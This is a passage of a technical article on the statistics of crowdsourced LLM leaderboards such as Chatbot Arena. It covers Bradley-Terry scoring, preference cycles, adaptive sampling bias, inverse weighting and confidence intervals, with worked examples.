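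Suppose three equally strong models share 10,000 votes. With equal sampling, the estimated score gap between any two models has a standard error of 4.9 points. If the operator shows one pair eight times as often as each of the other two pairs, the standard error for that pair falls to 3.8 points and the other two rise to 8.0. All three estimated gaps still approach their true value of zero as votes accumulate.

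### When Bradley-Terry fails

Now suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. It can arise even without inconsistent users. Suppose 20% of users rank the models A > B > C, 20% rank them B > C > A, and 20% rank them C > A > B. If the remaining 40% vote at random, all three win rates are 60%. In a simulation in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), about 6% of the possible mixes of the six rankings of three options produced a cycle.

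Under equal sampling, each model wins half its battles, and all three tie. If the operator instead shows A–B eight times as often as each other pair, 10,000 votes typically give this result:

| Model | Battles | Wins | Win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 5,200 | 58% | 1029 |
| C | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 1000 |
| B | 9,000 | 3,800 | 42% | 971 |

C has equally many battles against A and B and wins half of them overall, so its score has to lie midway between theirs. Let d be A's lead over B before conversion to Elo points, and let σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The equation for A is then

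8 · (0.6 − σ(d)) + (0.4 − σ(d/2)) = 0

The solution is d ≈ 0.332, and multiplying by 173.7 gives A a lead of 58 Elo points over B. The fitted scores predict that A beats C 54% of the time, although A loses 60% of those battles. The ordinary formula gives this lead a standard error of less than 4 points, so it looks reliable. Collecting more votes would only narrow the confidence interval around 58.

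Moving the extra battles to another pair puts another model in the lead:

| Pair shown eight times as often | 1029 | 1000 | 971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | A | C | B |
| B–C | B | A | C |
| C–A | C | B | A |

Even showing A–B twice as often as the other pairs gives A a 28-point lead over B. As the ratio grows, the lead approaches 70 points, which is what A's 60% win rate against B implies by itself.

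Dropping a pair entirely distorts the scores more. If the operator never shows A with C, the fit puts A about 70 points above B and B about 70 points above C. That puts A 141 points above C, even though C beats A 60% of the time. Hamilton and colleagues use sparse comparison graphs like this one to prove that whenever no set of scores reproduces the true win matrix, at least two choices of how often to sample each pair lead to different final scores.

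Adaptive sampling can keep such a ranking changing. Suppose the operator fits each month's votes separately and gives the extra battles to the previous month's top two models. After a month of extra A–B battles, A ranks first and C second. Extra C–A battles then put C first and B second, extra B–C battles put B first and A second, and the cycle repeats. The lead changes every month even though users' preferences stay the same. Hamilton and colleagues connect their result to an earlier finding that ratings may not converge when matchups depend on current ratings.

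*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) points out that unequal sampling can also produce a wrong order when there is no cycle. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time, A and B each beat C 60% of the time and D 90% of the time, and C beats D 60% of the time. A does at least as well as B against every opponent. But if the operator shows only A–C, C–D and B–D, the fit puts A 141 points above D and B 382 points above it, so B leads A by 241 points. This design is extreme, and comparing more of the pairs would usually produce smaller errors.

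Uniform sampling would give the right order in this example. Tang and colleagues prove that under uniform sampling, the fitted scores rank the models by their average win rates. That ranking is correct if, for any two models, the better one does at least as well against every opponent, as it does here. If the better model wins the direct comparison but does worse against some other opponents, the average win rates can rank the two wrongly even without a cycle.

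### The uniform-pair target

To get scores that don't depend on the sampling rule, an operator has to decide how much each pair should count. The uniform-pair target is the set of Bradley-Terry scores that fit best when every pair of models counts equally. For every model i, it satisfies

Σ_j (p_ij − f_ij) = 0

Each model's average predicted chance of winning therefore equals its Borda score, and the target ranks the models in Borda order. In the cyclic example, the target gives all three models the same score. An operator can estimate the target by sampling uniformly or by weighting the votes.

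Both LMSYS and Sargent et al. use this target. It is a choice about what the leaderboard should measure, and the votes can't show that it is the right one.

Like any ranking by Borda score, the ranking under the uniform-pair target can change when a model joins, even if the new model is a copy of an existing one. Suppose the operator adds an exact copy of C to the cyclic example. B beats both copies 60% of the time, and both copies beat A 60% of the time. The uniform-pair target now puts B 35 points above A, with both copies of C midway between them. A provider that enters several similar models can therefore change the order of its rivals even if those rivals perform exactly as before.

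An alternative is to weight each pair by how much people use the two models. If people use A and B eight times as much as C, multiplying the two models' usage gives A–B eight times the weight of any other pair. A's 58-point lead over B is then the intended answer. This target may suit a reader choosing between popular models, because battles against rarely used models have little influence.

The drawback is that scores would change with popularity even if the models' answers stayed the same. A provider could affect the ranking by offering free access to its model. The operator would also need usage figures from outside the arena, because its own sampling rule determines how often each model appears there.

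### How far real votes depart from Bradley-Terry

Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley-Terry model on 1.49 million Chatbot Arena battles between 129 models. They split the battles at random into two halves, used one half to build extra predictors, and checked whether these improved on Bradley-Terry in the other half. If the model were right, the extra predictors could help only by chance. They could not reject the model with their first set of predictors, but they could with a second set, with a p-value of about 0.001.

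The evidence against an exact fit is still fairly strong after doubling the p-value to allow for two attempts. But with so many votes, a test can detect departures too small to matter in practice. In the same study, rating systems that allow cycles predicted arena votes slightly worse than online Elo did.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found a more specific departure in 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. When two models are related, the better one wins more often than the scores predict. They measured this with a multiplier k on the score gap:

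ln(odds that i beats j) = k · (s_i − s_j)

Unrelated models have k = 1 by definition. The estimated k was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes within one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 battles against Llama 3 8B, leaving out ties, while the two models' results against shared opponents implied a win rate of only 60.3%.

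This is probably because related models share many strengths and weaknesses. These cancel in a direct comparison, so a small difference in quality decides more of the votes. The multipliers also depend on how voters use ties and how the fit treats them. When Bakshi and colleagues counted ties as half a win for each side, as Arena does, the three multipliers fell to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. A smaller set of votes from 2025 showed effects in the same direction, but the estimates were less precise.

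This kind of misspecification makes the gap between related models depend on the sampling rule. Llama 3 70B is about 105 points above Llama 3 8B based on their direct matchups, but about 73 points above based on their results against shared opponents. An operator that mostly pairs the two with each other will get a gap near 105 points, and one that mostly pairs them with other models will get a gap near 73. Bakshi and colleagues ran simulations based on their fit and found that about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate a related pair's win rate to within 3 percentage points. When votes were spread over other opponents, an error of about 2.5 percentage points remained however many votes were collected.

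Correcting for related models had little effect on the leaderboard as a whole because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. Scores changed by 2.2 points on average and by at most 8. More flexible statistical models, including one that allows cycles (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A), reduced the prediction error on new votes by at most about 0.02%.

Bakshi and colleagues also report that the results varied 1.71 times as much as chance would produce. If the excess is spread evenly over the 2,650 pairs in their main test, a typical true win rate differs from the fitted one by about 2 percentage points. This estimate is rough, and some of the excess variation may come from changes over time. For comparison, in a cycle with win rates of 52% instead of 60%, A would lead B by 11 points if A–B got eight times as many battles. In a pool of 50 models, the shift should usually be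 smaller, because each pair makes up less of a model's record.

Arenas may also differ in how well Bradley-Terry fits their votes. Wang and colleagues compared Inclusion Arena with Chatbot Arena using disc decomposition, a method that gives each model two numbers, u and v:

P(i beats j) = σ(u_i · v_j − v_i · u_j)

If every v equals 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model. Inclusion Arena's values of v were close to 1 and varied less than Chatbot Arena's. Wang and colleagues conclude that Inclusion Arena's votes are more transitive, meaning they contain fewer cycles, and attribute this to prompts from real use of apps.

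The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Wang and colleagues, who run Inclusion Arena, compared the two sets of values by eye on a plot, using only pairs with more than 2,000 comparisons. The two arenas also had different models. Moreover, v can vary without cycles. If every v is positive, the formula ranks the models consistently by u/v, and only the size of the gaps differs from Bradley-Terry.

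### When earlier votes steer later ones

Adaptive sampling can bias a simple average even when the model behind the scores is right. Suppose X and Y are equally strong, and the platform gives the pair a second vote only if X won the first. X's win rate can then turn out in three ways:

| First vote | Second vote | X's win rate | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | None | 0 | 50% |
| Win | Loss | 0.5 | 25% |
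| Win | Win | 1 | 25% |

The expected win rate is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.375, although X's true chance of winning is 0.5. X gets a second vote only after a win, so that vote can lower its average but never raise it. If the platform gave the second vote only after a loss, the expected win rate would be 0.625.

The individual votes are still fair. Across many such pairs, the platform collects an average of 1.5 votes and 0.75 wins per pair, so half of all votes are wins. The bias appears when the operator calculates a win rate for each pair and gives pairs with one vote the same weight as pairs with two.

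The bias shrinks as the number of votes grows. If the platform first collects 100 votes and adds another 100 only if X is ahead, the expected win rate is about 0.49, which is 1 percentage point, or about 7 Elo points, too low. By comparison, a win rate from 100 votes has a standard error of 5 percentage points. A policy that shows high-scoring models more often, as LMArena's did in September 2025, can have a similar effect, because a model with an unlucky start gets fewer battles to correct its score.

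A Bradley-Terry fit can use the votes without modelling how the operator picked the pairs. As Bakshi and colleagues point out, Arena's adaptive sampling depends only on votes already recorded. Given those votes, the probability of choosing a pair is therefore the same whatever the true scores are, and doesn't affect which scores make the observed votes most probable. The scores can still be biased in small samples. In the example with X and Y, the win rate that makes the observed votes most probable is the same biased average. The sampling also affects the scores if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, because frequently shown pairs count for more.

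### Confounding by time

The win matrix averages over the prompts that users send, and Sargent and colleagues assume that the distribution of these prompts stays the same. In a live arena, the mix of prompts and users can change from month to month. If the operator samples a new model heavily this month, that model's score mostly reflects this month's prompts and users, while an older model's score also reflects earlier months.

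Suppose a new model beats an established rival in 60% of battles on code and 40% of battles on writing. If prompts are split evenly between the two, the models are level. But the launch attracts programmers, and for one month 70% of prompts are about code. The new model then wins 54% of its battles, which looks like a 28-point lead on the Elo scale.

How long this lead lasts depends on the sampling rule. If the model gets ten times its usual traffic in the launch month and normal traffic for the next 11 months, 48% of its votes after a year come from the launch month, and its score is still about 13 points too high. With the same traffic every month, the error would be about 2 points.

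LMSYS saw spikes in votes when it added models or updated the leaderboard, although these spikes don't prove that the mix of users changed.

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that the mix of votes affects rankings. It analysed about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages and fitted separate rankings for different language families. Each of the top five models overall moved by an average of between 5 and 14 places in these rankings, and Grok-4 fell to 52nd among users of Afro-Asiatic languages.

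Some of these differences are probably noise. Moondra and colleagues included groups with as few as 50 votes, and connecting 52 models takes at least 51 votes. But grouping votes by language separated the models' scores far more than grouping them at random or by hour did. A change in users' languages is therefore a more plausible source of confounding than time alone.

Bakshi and colleagues checked whether timing explained their results for related models. When they gave each model a separate score for every week, the multipliers barely changed, at 1.36, 1.23 and 1.13, so changes over time probably didn't cause the effect. Timing could still confound ordinary leaderboard scores, which combine votes from many months.

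A direct battle is a fair comparison for the prompt and user involved, because both models answer the same request. Confounding arises when the fit uses battles from different months to compare two models. An operator can reduce it by continuing to sample a new model after its launch and pairing it with older models during the same period. LMSYS did this with two versions of GPT-4 in 2023. Weighting the votes can't make up for the missing battles from the months before a model joined.

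Weekly scores would also reduce the confounding, but they would be much less precise. At 1,500 votes a day, each of 50 models would have about 420 battles a week, and the gap between two evenly matched models would have a standard error of about 24 points.

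## Correcting the scores by inverse weighting

An operator that shows some pairs more often than others can rebalance the votes afterwards by inverse weighting, which makes a vote on a rarely shown pair count for more. This can remove the effect of the sampling rule on the scores, but it makes them less precise, and it can't provide data on pairs that were never shown.

### Correcting the win rates

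The numbers that LMSYS records for its pair-selection rule also give an estimate of each win rate. For pair a in battle t, the number is:

X_t(a) = H_t / P_t(a) if the platform showed pair a, and 0 if it showed another pair

H_t is 1 if the second-listed model won and 0 if it lost. P_t(a) is the pair probability at the time of that battle. The estimated win rate is the average of X_t(a) over all battles, including those between other models. If the second-listed model's true chance of winning is θ(a), the expected value of each number is

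P_t(a) · θ(a) / P_t(a) + (1 − P_t(a)) · 0 = θ(a)

The pair probability P_t(a) cancels, so the average is unbiased. This is still true when earlier votes determine P_t(a), because the platform sets it before the user votes.

Weighting can't repair the earlier example in which X and Y get a second vote only if X wins the first, because after a loss the probability is zero. Suppose instead that the first battle is always X–Y, and the second is X–Y with a probability of 90% after a win for X and 10% after a loss. X and Y are equally strong, but X's plain win rate averages 0.40. The weighted estimate averages 0.50:

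| X's first vote | Second battle | Weighted estimate | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | No win for X | 0 | 47.5% |
| Loss | X wins | 5 | 2.5% |
| Win | No win for X | 0.5 | 27.5% |
| Win | X wins | 1.06 | 22.5% |

The estimate of X's win rate is right on average, but one time in 40 it is 500%. Dividing by the sum of the pair's weights instead of the number of battles lowers that 500% to 91% and keeps every estimate between 0% and 100%, but it introduces a slight bias in small samples.

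### Correcting the scores

For the scores, LMSYS puts the same weights into the Bradley-Terry fit. The operator looks for the scores that maximise

Σ_t (1 / P(A_t)) · [ H_t · ln p_t + (1 − H_t) · ln(1 − p_t) ]

Here A_t is the pair in battle t, and p_t is the Bradley-Terry probability that its second-listed model wins. (The published equation uses the first-listed model's probability, which is the same sign error as in the paper's formula for a win.)

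Unequal sampling makes an unweighted fit multiply each pair's error by its pair probability P_ij. The weights cancel that factor. With unlimited votes, the weighted scores satisfy, for every model i,

Σ_j P_ij · (1 / P_ij) · (p_ij − f_ij) = Σ_j (p_ij − f_ij) = 0

This is the condition for the uniform-pair target. To reach a different target, the operator multiplies each weight by the pair's intended share. If a pair of popular models should count eight times as much as any other pair, its votes get a weight of 8/P instead of 1/P.

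In the three-model cycle, the operator showed A–B eight times as often as each other pair, and A came out 58 points ahead of B. Only the ratios between weights matter, so the operator can use 1/8, 1 and 1:

| Pair | Votes | Wins for the first model | Weight | Weighted votes | Weighted wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 8,000 | 4,800 | 1/8 | 1,000 | 600 |
| B–C | 1,000 | 600 | 1 | 1,000 | 600 |
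| C–A | 1,000 | 600 | 1 | 1,000 | 600 |

Each model now has 1,000 weighted wins in 2,000 weighted battles, and the three scores are equal.

Scores that reach the target can still predict some pairs poorly. Llama 3 70B leads Llama 3 8B by about 105 points in direct battles, but by about 73 points based on shared opponents. In a weighted fit with 50 models, the direct battles count for only about 4% of the estimate, so the estimated gap is roughly 74 points. That figure no longer depends on how often the two models met, but their direct battles are still a better guide to how they compare with each other.

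### What weighting costs

When a few votes carry most of the weight, the scores depend heavily on how those few votes turned out. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted votes that would give roughly the same precision:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

where w is the weight of each vote. In the cycle, the weights add up to 3,000. Their squares add up to 8,000/64 + 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,125. The effective sample size is therefore 3,000² / 2,125, or about 4,200, so the weighting costs the operator the equivalent of almost 5,800 of its 10,000 votes.

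The loss is larger for some gaps between models than for others. The table gives standard errors in Elo points for three equally strong models and 10,000 votes.

| Sampling and fit | A–B | A–C and B–C |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling, no weights | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| A–B eight times as often, no weights | 3.8 | 8.0 |
| A–B eight times as often, weighted | 5.8 | 8.3 |

The operator showed the A–B pair more often to measure the gap between their scores more precisely. After weighting, the estimate of that gap is less precise than it would have been under equal sampling, because the weighted fit gives the few battles against C as much influence as the many between A and B.

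The same thing happens in larger pools. Suppose group k contains a share u_k of the pairs and receives a share v_k of the N votes. With weights that make every pair count equally, the effective sample size is

N / Σ (u_k² / v_k)

In one example of proximity sampling, the permitted band contains 28% of all pairs. The operator draws some battles uniformly from all pairs and the rest from inside the band.

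| Battles drawn uniformly | Effective sample size as a share of votes |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 64% |
| 10% | 14% |
| 1% | 1.4% |

These figures are only a guide, because they treat all votes as equally informative before weighting. But they show a conflict between adaptive sampling and inverse weighting. Proximity sampling saves votes by relying on the Bradley-Terry model to infer results for distant pairs from votes on close ones. Inverse weighting doesn't rely on the model in this way, and gives the few votes on a distant pair as much total weight as the many votes on a close pair. An operator that always intends to weight every pair equally therefore has little reason to sample them very unequally.

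Milder adjustments reduce the effective sample size much less. In the earlier pool of 200 models, where ten leading models have a sampling weight of 4 and the rest have 1, the effective sample size is about 82% of the votes.

Sargent and colleagues reduce the variance with an AI judge, which predicts the vote for every pair on a large set of extra prompts. Their method subtracts a multiple of the judge's prediction from each human vote and applies inverse weights only to the difference. It then adds back the same multiple of the judge's predictions on the extra prompts, so any bias in the judge cancels on average. If the judge agrees with 80% of voters on an evenly matched pair, the best multiple is 0.6, and the variance from the human votes falls by 36%.

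With a good judge, the operator can show costly or unpopular pairs less often. Sargent and colleagues report that this cut evaluation costs by up to 53% in simulations without a loss of precision. An arena would also have to pay for every model's answer to each extra prompt, though, because a judge that compares answers needs them all.

### Logged probabilities or observed frequencies

An operator can calculate the weights from the probabilities it logged when it drew each pair, or from how often each pair appears in the votes. The two methods usually give similar scores when there are plenty of votes and the sampling rule doesn't change, but they differ in four situations.

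The first is estimating a single win rate. Suppose a pair has a 0.001 probability of being chosen for each battle, so its expected count in 10,000 battles is ten. By chance it appears 14 times, and the second-listed model wins seven. LMSYS's formula divides seven by the expected count and gives a win rate of 70%, while weighting by the observed frequency divides by 14 and gives 50%. For an evenly matched pair with this probability, the standard error is about 22 percentage points with LMSYS's formula and about 16 with observed frequencies. When the second-listed model wins 90% of the time, the errors are about 30 and 9.5. Observed frequencies are clearly better here because they remove the luck in how often the pair came up.

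When pairs have few votes, it is better to weight a score fit by the inverse of the logged sampling probabilities than by the inverse of the observed frequencies. If 200 models share 213,576 votes under uniform sampling, each pair has about 11 votes on average, but some have four and others 20. The logged probabilities are all equal, so the fit needs no weights. Using observed frequencies would give a vote on a four-vote pair five times the weight of a vote on a 20-vote pair, which would cut the effective sample size by about a tenth for no benefit.

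Logged probabilities also help when the sampling rule changes over time. In the earlier example of a new model whose launch attracted programmers, the model got ten times its usual traffic in the first month, and its score was still about 13 points too high after a year. Weighting by the logged probabilities gives each launch-month vote a tenth of the weight of a later vote, so every month counts equally and the error falls to about 2 points. Weighting by a single frequency for the whole year gives all of the pair's votes the same weight and leaves the error at about 13 points. LMSYS's formula uses one fixed probability per pair, while Sargent and colleagues use the probability at the time of each battle.

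The last situation is missing votes. Suppose users vote on 90% of the A–B matchups they see but only 60% of the A–D ones. If the operator bases the weights on how often it shows each pair, A–D counts only two-thirds as much as it should relative to A–B. Filters have a similar effect. In July 2025, Arena was removing about 10% of votes as repeated prompts and almost 4% for attempts to reveal the models' identities. Basing the weights on how many votes each pair actually received adjusts for the lost votes. Neither method can correct for a difference between the users who voted and those who left without voting.

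### Arena's change of July 2025

On 23 July 2025, Arena announced an "improved reweighting scheme" that weights battles in inverse proportion to how often they appear. Its stated reasons were that new models start with few votes and retired models can't collect more. Arena reported that the scheme widened confidence intervals and produced more ties, especially on leaderboards with few votes per model, such as vision.

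Wider confidence intervals can make a model's rank less certain. Arena currently gives each model a unique raw rank and a rank spread, which runs from the best to the worst rank that the confidence intervals allow. If neighbouring models are 5 points apart and every interval is ±11 points, the interval of a model in the middle of the table overlaps with those of four models on each side, so its spread covers nine ranks. If weighting cuts the effective sample size to 64%, the intervals widen to about ±14 points, the overlap extends to five models on each side, and the spread grows to 11 ranks.

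Arena's wording and LMArena's published example for Arena-Rank, the open software that computes the scores, both suggest that the weights come from observed frequencies. The example gives the software only the two model names and the winner of each battle, so any weights calculated from that input must come from counts. The example sets no weighting option, and LMArena's package page doesn't give the default, so the printed scores may not be weighted.

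It is less clear whether the scheme weights pairs or models. A battle can be frequent or rare only in the sense that its pairing is, which suggests pairs. But Arena's reasons for the scheme are about models, and LMArena's announcement of Arena-Rank describes the feature as fair treatment for models with fewer battles. LMArena doesn't mention a cap on the weights in either description.

Anyone can settle both questions by running the software, with reweighting switched on, on made-up votes from the three-model cycle. The split of 8,000, 1,000 and 1,000 votes gives a different result for each possibility:

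| What the software weights | A's lead over B |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 points |
| Models, dividing by the product of the two models' battle counts | 24 points |
| Pairs | 0 points |

If the lead is zero, the tester can check whether the weights are capped by cutting the two smaller counts to ten votes each, with six wins for the favourite. A will move ahead if the weights are capped; otherwise the lead will stay at zero.

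### Do the scores stay unbiased however the operator samples?

Inverse weighting can make the scores unbiased only if the target is defined, every pair in the target has a positive probability of being sampled, and the prompts and users are comparable across pairs. Arena therefore goes too far when it claims in its sampling policy that "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set, the Arena scores remain unbiased".

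In 2024, LMSYS defined its target by choosing to count every pair of models equally. Arena's policy doesn't define a target, and its changelog refers only to a leaderboard that is "equally representative of all models". This matters because retired models still affect the scores. Arena explained in August 2025 that battles against retired models help to measure the models still on the leaderboard. A full definition of the target would specify whether pairs that include a retired model count as much as pairs of current models.

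The policy rules out some pairs. Every battle has to include a public model, so two unreleased models can never be paired. A retired model also can't be paired with one that joins later. The weight for such a pair would be one divided by zero, and there are no votes to apply it to.

When two models never battle each other, the Bradley-Terry fit still scores both, but it estimates the gap between them indirectly, through other opponents. In the cycle without any A–C battles, weighting leaves A's false 141-point lead over C unchanged, because the other two pairs have equal numbers of votes. The only remedy is to run the missing battles, as LMSYS did when it brought back an old version of GPT-4. This is possible only while someone still serves the model.

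Comparable prompts and users are the hardest condition to meet. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes collected between 17 April and 25 July 2025, focuses on how the data changed over time. A larger shift followed in 2026, when Arena began counting votes from battles that interrupt a direct chat. These battles involve longer and harder prompts, with more coding. Arena also decided to retroactively add such votes from March to May 2026, which affects only models that were active then.

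Arena corrects for two voting biases in these battles, but the correction doesn't give all pairs the same mix of prompts. If 70% of one pair's votes come from coding prompts and another pair's votes are split evenly between coding and writing, inverse weights make the two pairs count equally, but their prompt mixes still differ. An operator could correct for this difference by weighting each type of prompt separately, provided every pair has votes of every type.

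Even if all three conditions hold, the scores are biased, because a score depends on the logarithm of the odds, and the average of a logarithm generally differs from the logarithm of the average. If one model beats another 75% of the time, the gap estimated from 50 direct votes will be about 5 points too large on average. This bias is small next to the standard error of 57 points, and it shrinks toward zero as votes accumulate.

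For models that were available for sampling at the same time and were judged on comparable prompts by comparable users, the sampling rule doesn't change the values that the weighted scores approach as votes accumulate, provided it gives every pair a positive probability. The rule still strongly affects how many votes are needed to get close to those values.

### Capping extreme weights

An operator can limit the loss of precision by setting a maximum weight. The rarest pairs then count for less than their full share, which brings back part of the bias. In the cycle with an 8:1:1 split and 10,000 votes, the trade-off looks like this:

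| Largest weight as a multiple of the smallest | Effective sample size | Standard error of A–B | A's false lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (no cap) | 4,200 | 5.8 | 0 |
| 4 | 6,400 | 4.4 | 28 |
| 2 | 9,000 | 3.9 | 47 |
| 1 (no weights) | 10,000 | 3.8 | 58 |

A cap is a bad choice here, because lowering it from 8 to 4 reduces the standard error by 1.4 points but adds a bias of 28 points.

Real votes seem to depart from the Bradley-Terry model much less than this. In a cycle with win rates of 52% instead of 60%, the same cap leaves a bias of about 5.6 points. The better choice depends on the number of votes, because more votes shrink the random error but not the bias. For the A–B gap, the cap gives a smaller average squared error below about 4,600 votes, and full weighting gives a smaller one above that.

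The effective sample size rises as the cap gets tighter, even when the scores get worse, so it doesn't reveal this trade-off. An operator that uses a cap should also publish the difference between each model's capped and uncapped scores, which estimates the bias from capping. That estimate is noisy when a few heavily weighted votes dominate the uncapped fit, so the operator should resample the votes to see how much the difference varies.

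### A procedure for the operator

1. Define the target. The operator lists the models and the period it covers, and decides how much each pair should count.
2. Log the probability of the pair for every matchup shown, along with the time, the models available, and whether the user voted. If the program draws two models by weight, as the 2024 FastChat code did for models without preferred rivals, the pair probability is (w_i · w_j / S) · (1/(S − w_i) + 1/(S − w_j)), where w_i and w_j are the two models' sampling weights and S is the sum of all the weights.
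3. Keep an exploration floor. Sargent and colleagues use P(a) = ε + (1 − Mε) · ρ(a), where ε is the floor, M is the number of pairs, and ρ(a) is the probability that the operator would otherwise choose.
4. Fit the scores with and without weights, and compare them.
5. Check the effective sample size for the whole leaderboard and for each model. If a few votes dominate, refit with a cap and publish the difference.

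The floor in step 3 has a convenient property. The product Mε is the share of battles that the operator in effect draws uniformly, and the effective sample size can't be expected to fall below that share of the votes. With 50 models and a floor of 1 in 12,250, for example, 10% of battles are uniform. No pair then needs a weight more than ten times what it would have under uniform sampling, and at least about 10% of the sample survives the weighting. Raising the floor to 1 in 2,450 guarantees about half. (Why exploration has to continue indefinitely is a matter for the theory of confidence intervals.)

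The comparison in step 4 tests whether the Bradley-Terry model is good enough for the sampling rule in use. If the model holds, the weighted and unweighted gaps should differ only by chance, and with many votes the standard error of the difference is

√( (weighted standard error)² − (unweighted standard error)² )

For A–B, this standard error is √(5.8² − 3.8²), or about 4.4 points with 10,000 votes. A difference of 58 points is many times larger, so the operator should use the weighted scores. In the 52% cycle, the difference is about 11 points, or 2.6 standard errors, which is still fairly strong evidence. With only 1,000 votes, the standard error would be about 14 points and the test would probably miss a difference of that size. A small difference between the two fits is therefore reassuring only if the test could have detected one large enough to matter. A changing mix of prompts can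 also make the two fits differ, so the operator should repeat the comparison within shorter periods before attributing the difference to a failure of the Bradley-Terry model.

### When to leave the votes unweighted

If the Bradley-Terry model holds, both fits approach the same scores, and the unweighted fit is more precise. The unweighted fit can also be better when the model is slightly wrong. In the 52% cycle with an 8:1:1 split, its estimate of the A–B gap has the smaller average squared error until the operator has about 1,500 votes. Above that, its 11-point bias adds more error than the extra noise from weighting would.

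A new leaderboard category or a model in its first days is likely to be below that kind of threshold. The operator can use unweighted scores to choose opponents and publish early estimates, then switch to weighted scores as votes accumulate. It should set the vote count for the switch in advance, so that nobody can pick whichever fit favours a particular model.

The unweighted fit also suits an operator that deliberately shows pairs in proportion to how much they should count. If an operator uses proximity sampling with very little exploration, weighting may leave too few effective votes for useful scores. The operator then has to rely on the Bradley-Terry model for distant comparisons, and should tell readers that the scores depend on that model.

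## Confidence intervals when earlier votes steer later pairs

Leaderboards usually print a 95% confidence interval beside each score. The textbook interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It assumes that votes are independent, that the analyst fixed the number of votes in advance, and that the statistical model behind the scores is correct. An arena with adaptive sampling can break all three assumptions.

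Suppose models X and Y are equally strong and the platform plans 1,000 battles between them. After every 100 votes, it calculates the standard 95% interval for X's win rate, and it stops showing the pair if the whole interval lies below 50%. Because only bad runs for X stop the sampling, X ends up with an interval entirely below 50% in about 10% of cases instead of 2.5%. The interval then contains the true win rate only about 88% of the time.

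### The sandwich variance

Inverse weighting also makes the textbook formula give wrong standard errors, even if the pair probabilities never change. For example, an arena might collect 10,000 votes on three equally strong models and show A–B eight times as often as each of the other two pairs. The operator can use weights of 1/8, 1 and 1, or one over each pair probability, which gives 1.25, 10 and 10. Both sets give the same scores. The correct standard error for the A–B gap is 5.8 points, but the textbook formula gives 9.0 with the first set and 2.8 with the second, because it counts a weight of 10 as ten votes.

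The sandwich variance solves this problem. For T battles, it is

variance of the scores ≈ J⁻¹ · V · J⁻¹ / T

J measures how sharply the fit worsens as the scores move away from their best values. V measures how much a single vote's pull on the scores varies from battle to battle. The formula is called a sandwich because V sits between two copies of J⁻¹. If the operator multiplies every weight by ten, J grows tenfold and V a hundredfold, so the result stays the same. If the Bradley-Terry model is right and every weight is 1, V equals J and the formula reduces to the textbook one. If the model is wrong, the sandwich still measures the random error around the best-fitting scores.

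In a 2024 paper, LMSYS compared sandwich intervals with bootstrap intervals and chose sandwich intervals because they were narrower in large samples. A bootstrap draws many new datasets at random from the existing votes, refits the scores on each, and measures how much the scores vary. But according to Arena, the leaderboard used the bootstrap until July 2025. The two accounts conflict, unless the live site switched later than the paper suggests.

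Arena then switched to a closed-form calculation that uses the sandwich variance from the central limit theorem for M-estimators, a class that includes the Bradley-Terry fit. Arena found that the new intervals closely matched the bootstrap ones and took far less computing time. The agreement is a good check on the arithmetic, but it doesn't test the effect of adaptive sampling. An ordinary bootstrap redraws the votes without rerunning the rule that picked the pairs, so both methods could be wrong in the same way.

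### Conditions for valid intervals

Sargent and colleagues prove that sandwich intervals work under adaptive sampling if the fit uses inverse weights and four conditions hold:

1. The pair probabilities settle down as votes accumulate, so that early luck doesn't determine the long-run sampling.
2. Every pair's probability stays above an exploration floor.
3. The platform picks each pair without knowing the coming vote. It may use the prompt and all earlier votes.
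4. No model is certain to beat another.

They also assume that prompts and votes come independently from a population that doesn't change. LMSYS had already stated the first two conditions in 2024 for its estimates of the win matrix.

The first condition is harder to meet than it looks. If a platform gives most battles to the current top five models, and the fifth and sixth are exactly equal in strength, they keep swapping places and the probabilities never settle. A rule whose probabilities change gradually with the scores avoids this. On a live arena, every new model also changes the probabilities, so the theorem fits best when the pool stays fixed. The third condition usually holds because the site draws the pair before either model answers. It would fail if the operator could replace a pair after seeing the answers.

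Sargent and colleagues tested the intervals on ten models and real prompts, using a reward model (a program that scores answers) in place of voters. Each run had 10,000 battles, about 10% of them between pairs drawn uniformly at random. The table gives the share of 90% intervals that contained the true gap, for the pair out of 45 where that share was lowest.

| Rule for the other 90% of battles | Unweighted fit | Weighted fit |
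|---|---|---|
| Pairs from the current top five | 40% | 88% |
| Mostly pairs with close scores | 50% | 87% |
| Chatbot Arena's 2024 rule, with p(1 − p) as the variance | 88% | 88% |
| Triple weight for the top 30% of models | 72% | 88% |

The unweighted fit did well only under the 2024 rule, which spreads battles almost evenly. The simulated votes don't follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the unweighted scores approach a different target, which causes some of the failures. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the effect of dependence between votes.

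### How the pair probability enters the variance

For a weighted fit, the middle of the sandwich is

V = Σ_a (1 / P_a) · E[(Y_a − f_a)²] · c_a c_aᵀ

Here P_a is the long-run probability of showing pair a, Y_a is the vote (1 if the first model wins), and f_a is the fitted probability that the first model wins. The vector c_a has 1 for the first model, −1 for the second and 0 elsewhere. Halving how often the platform shows a pair doubles that pair's contribution to V.

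With three equally strong models, the variance of the A–B gap, before conversion to Elo points, is

(4/9) · (4/P_AB + 1/P_BC + 1/P_CA) / T

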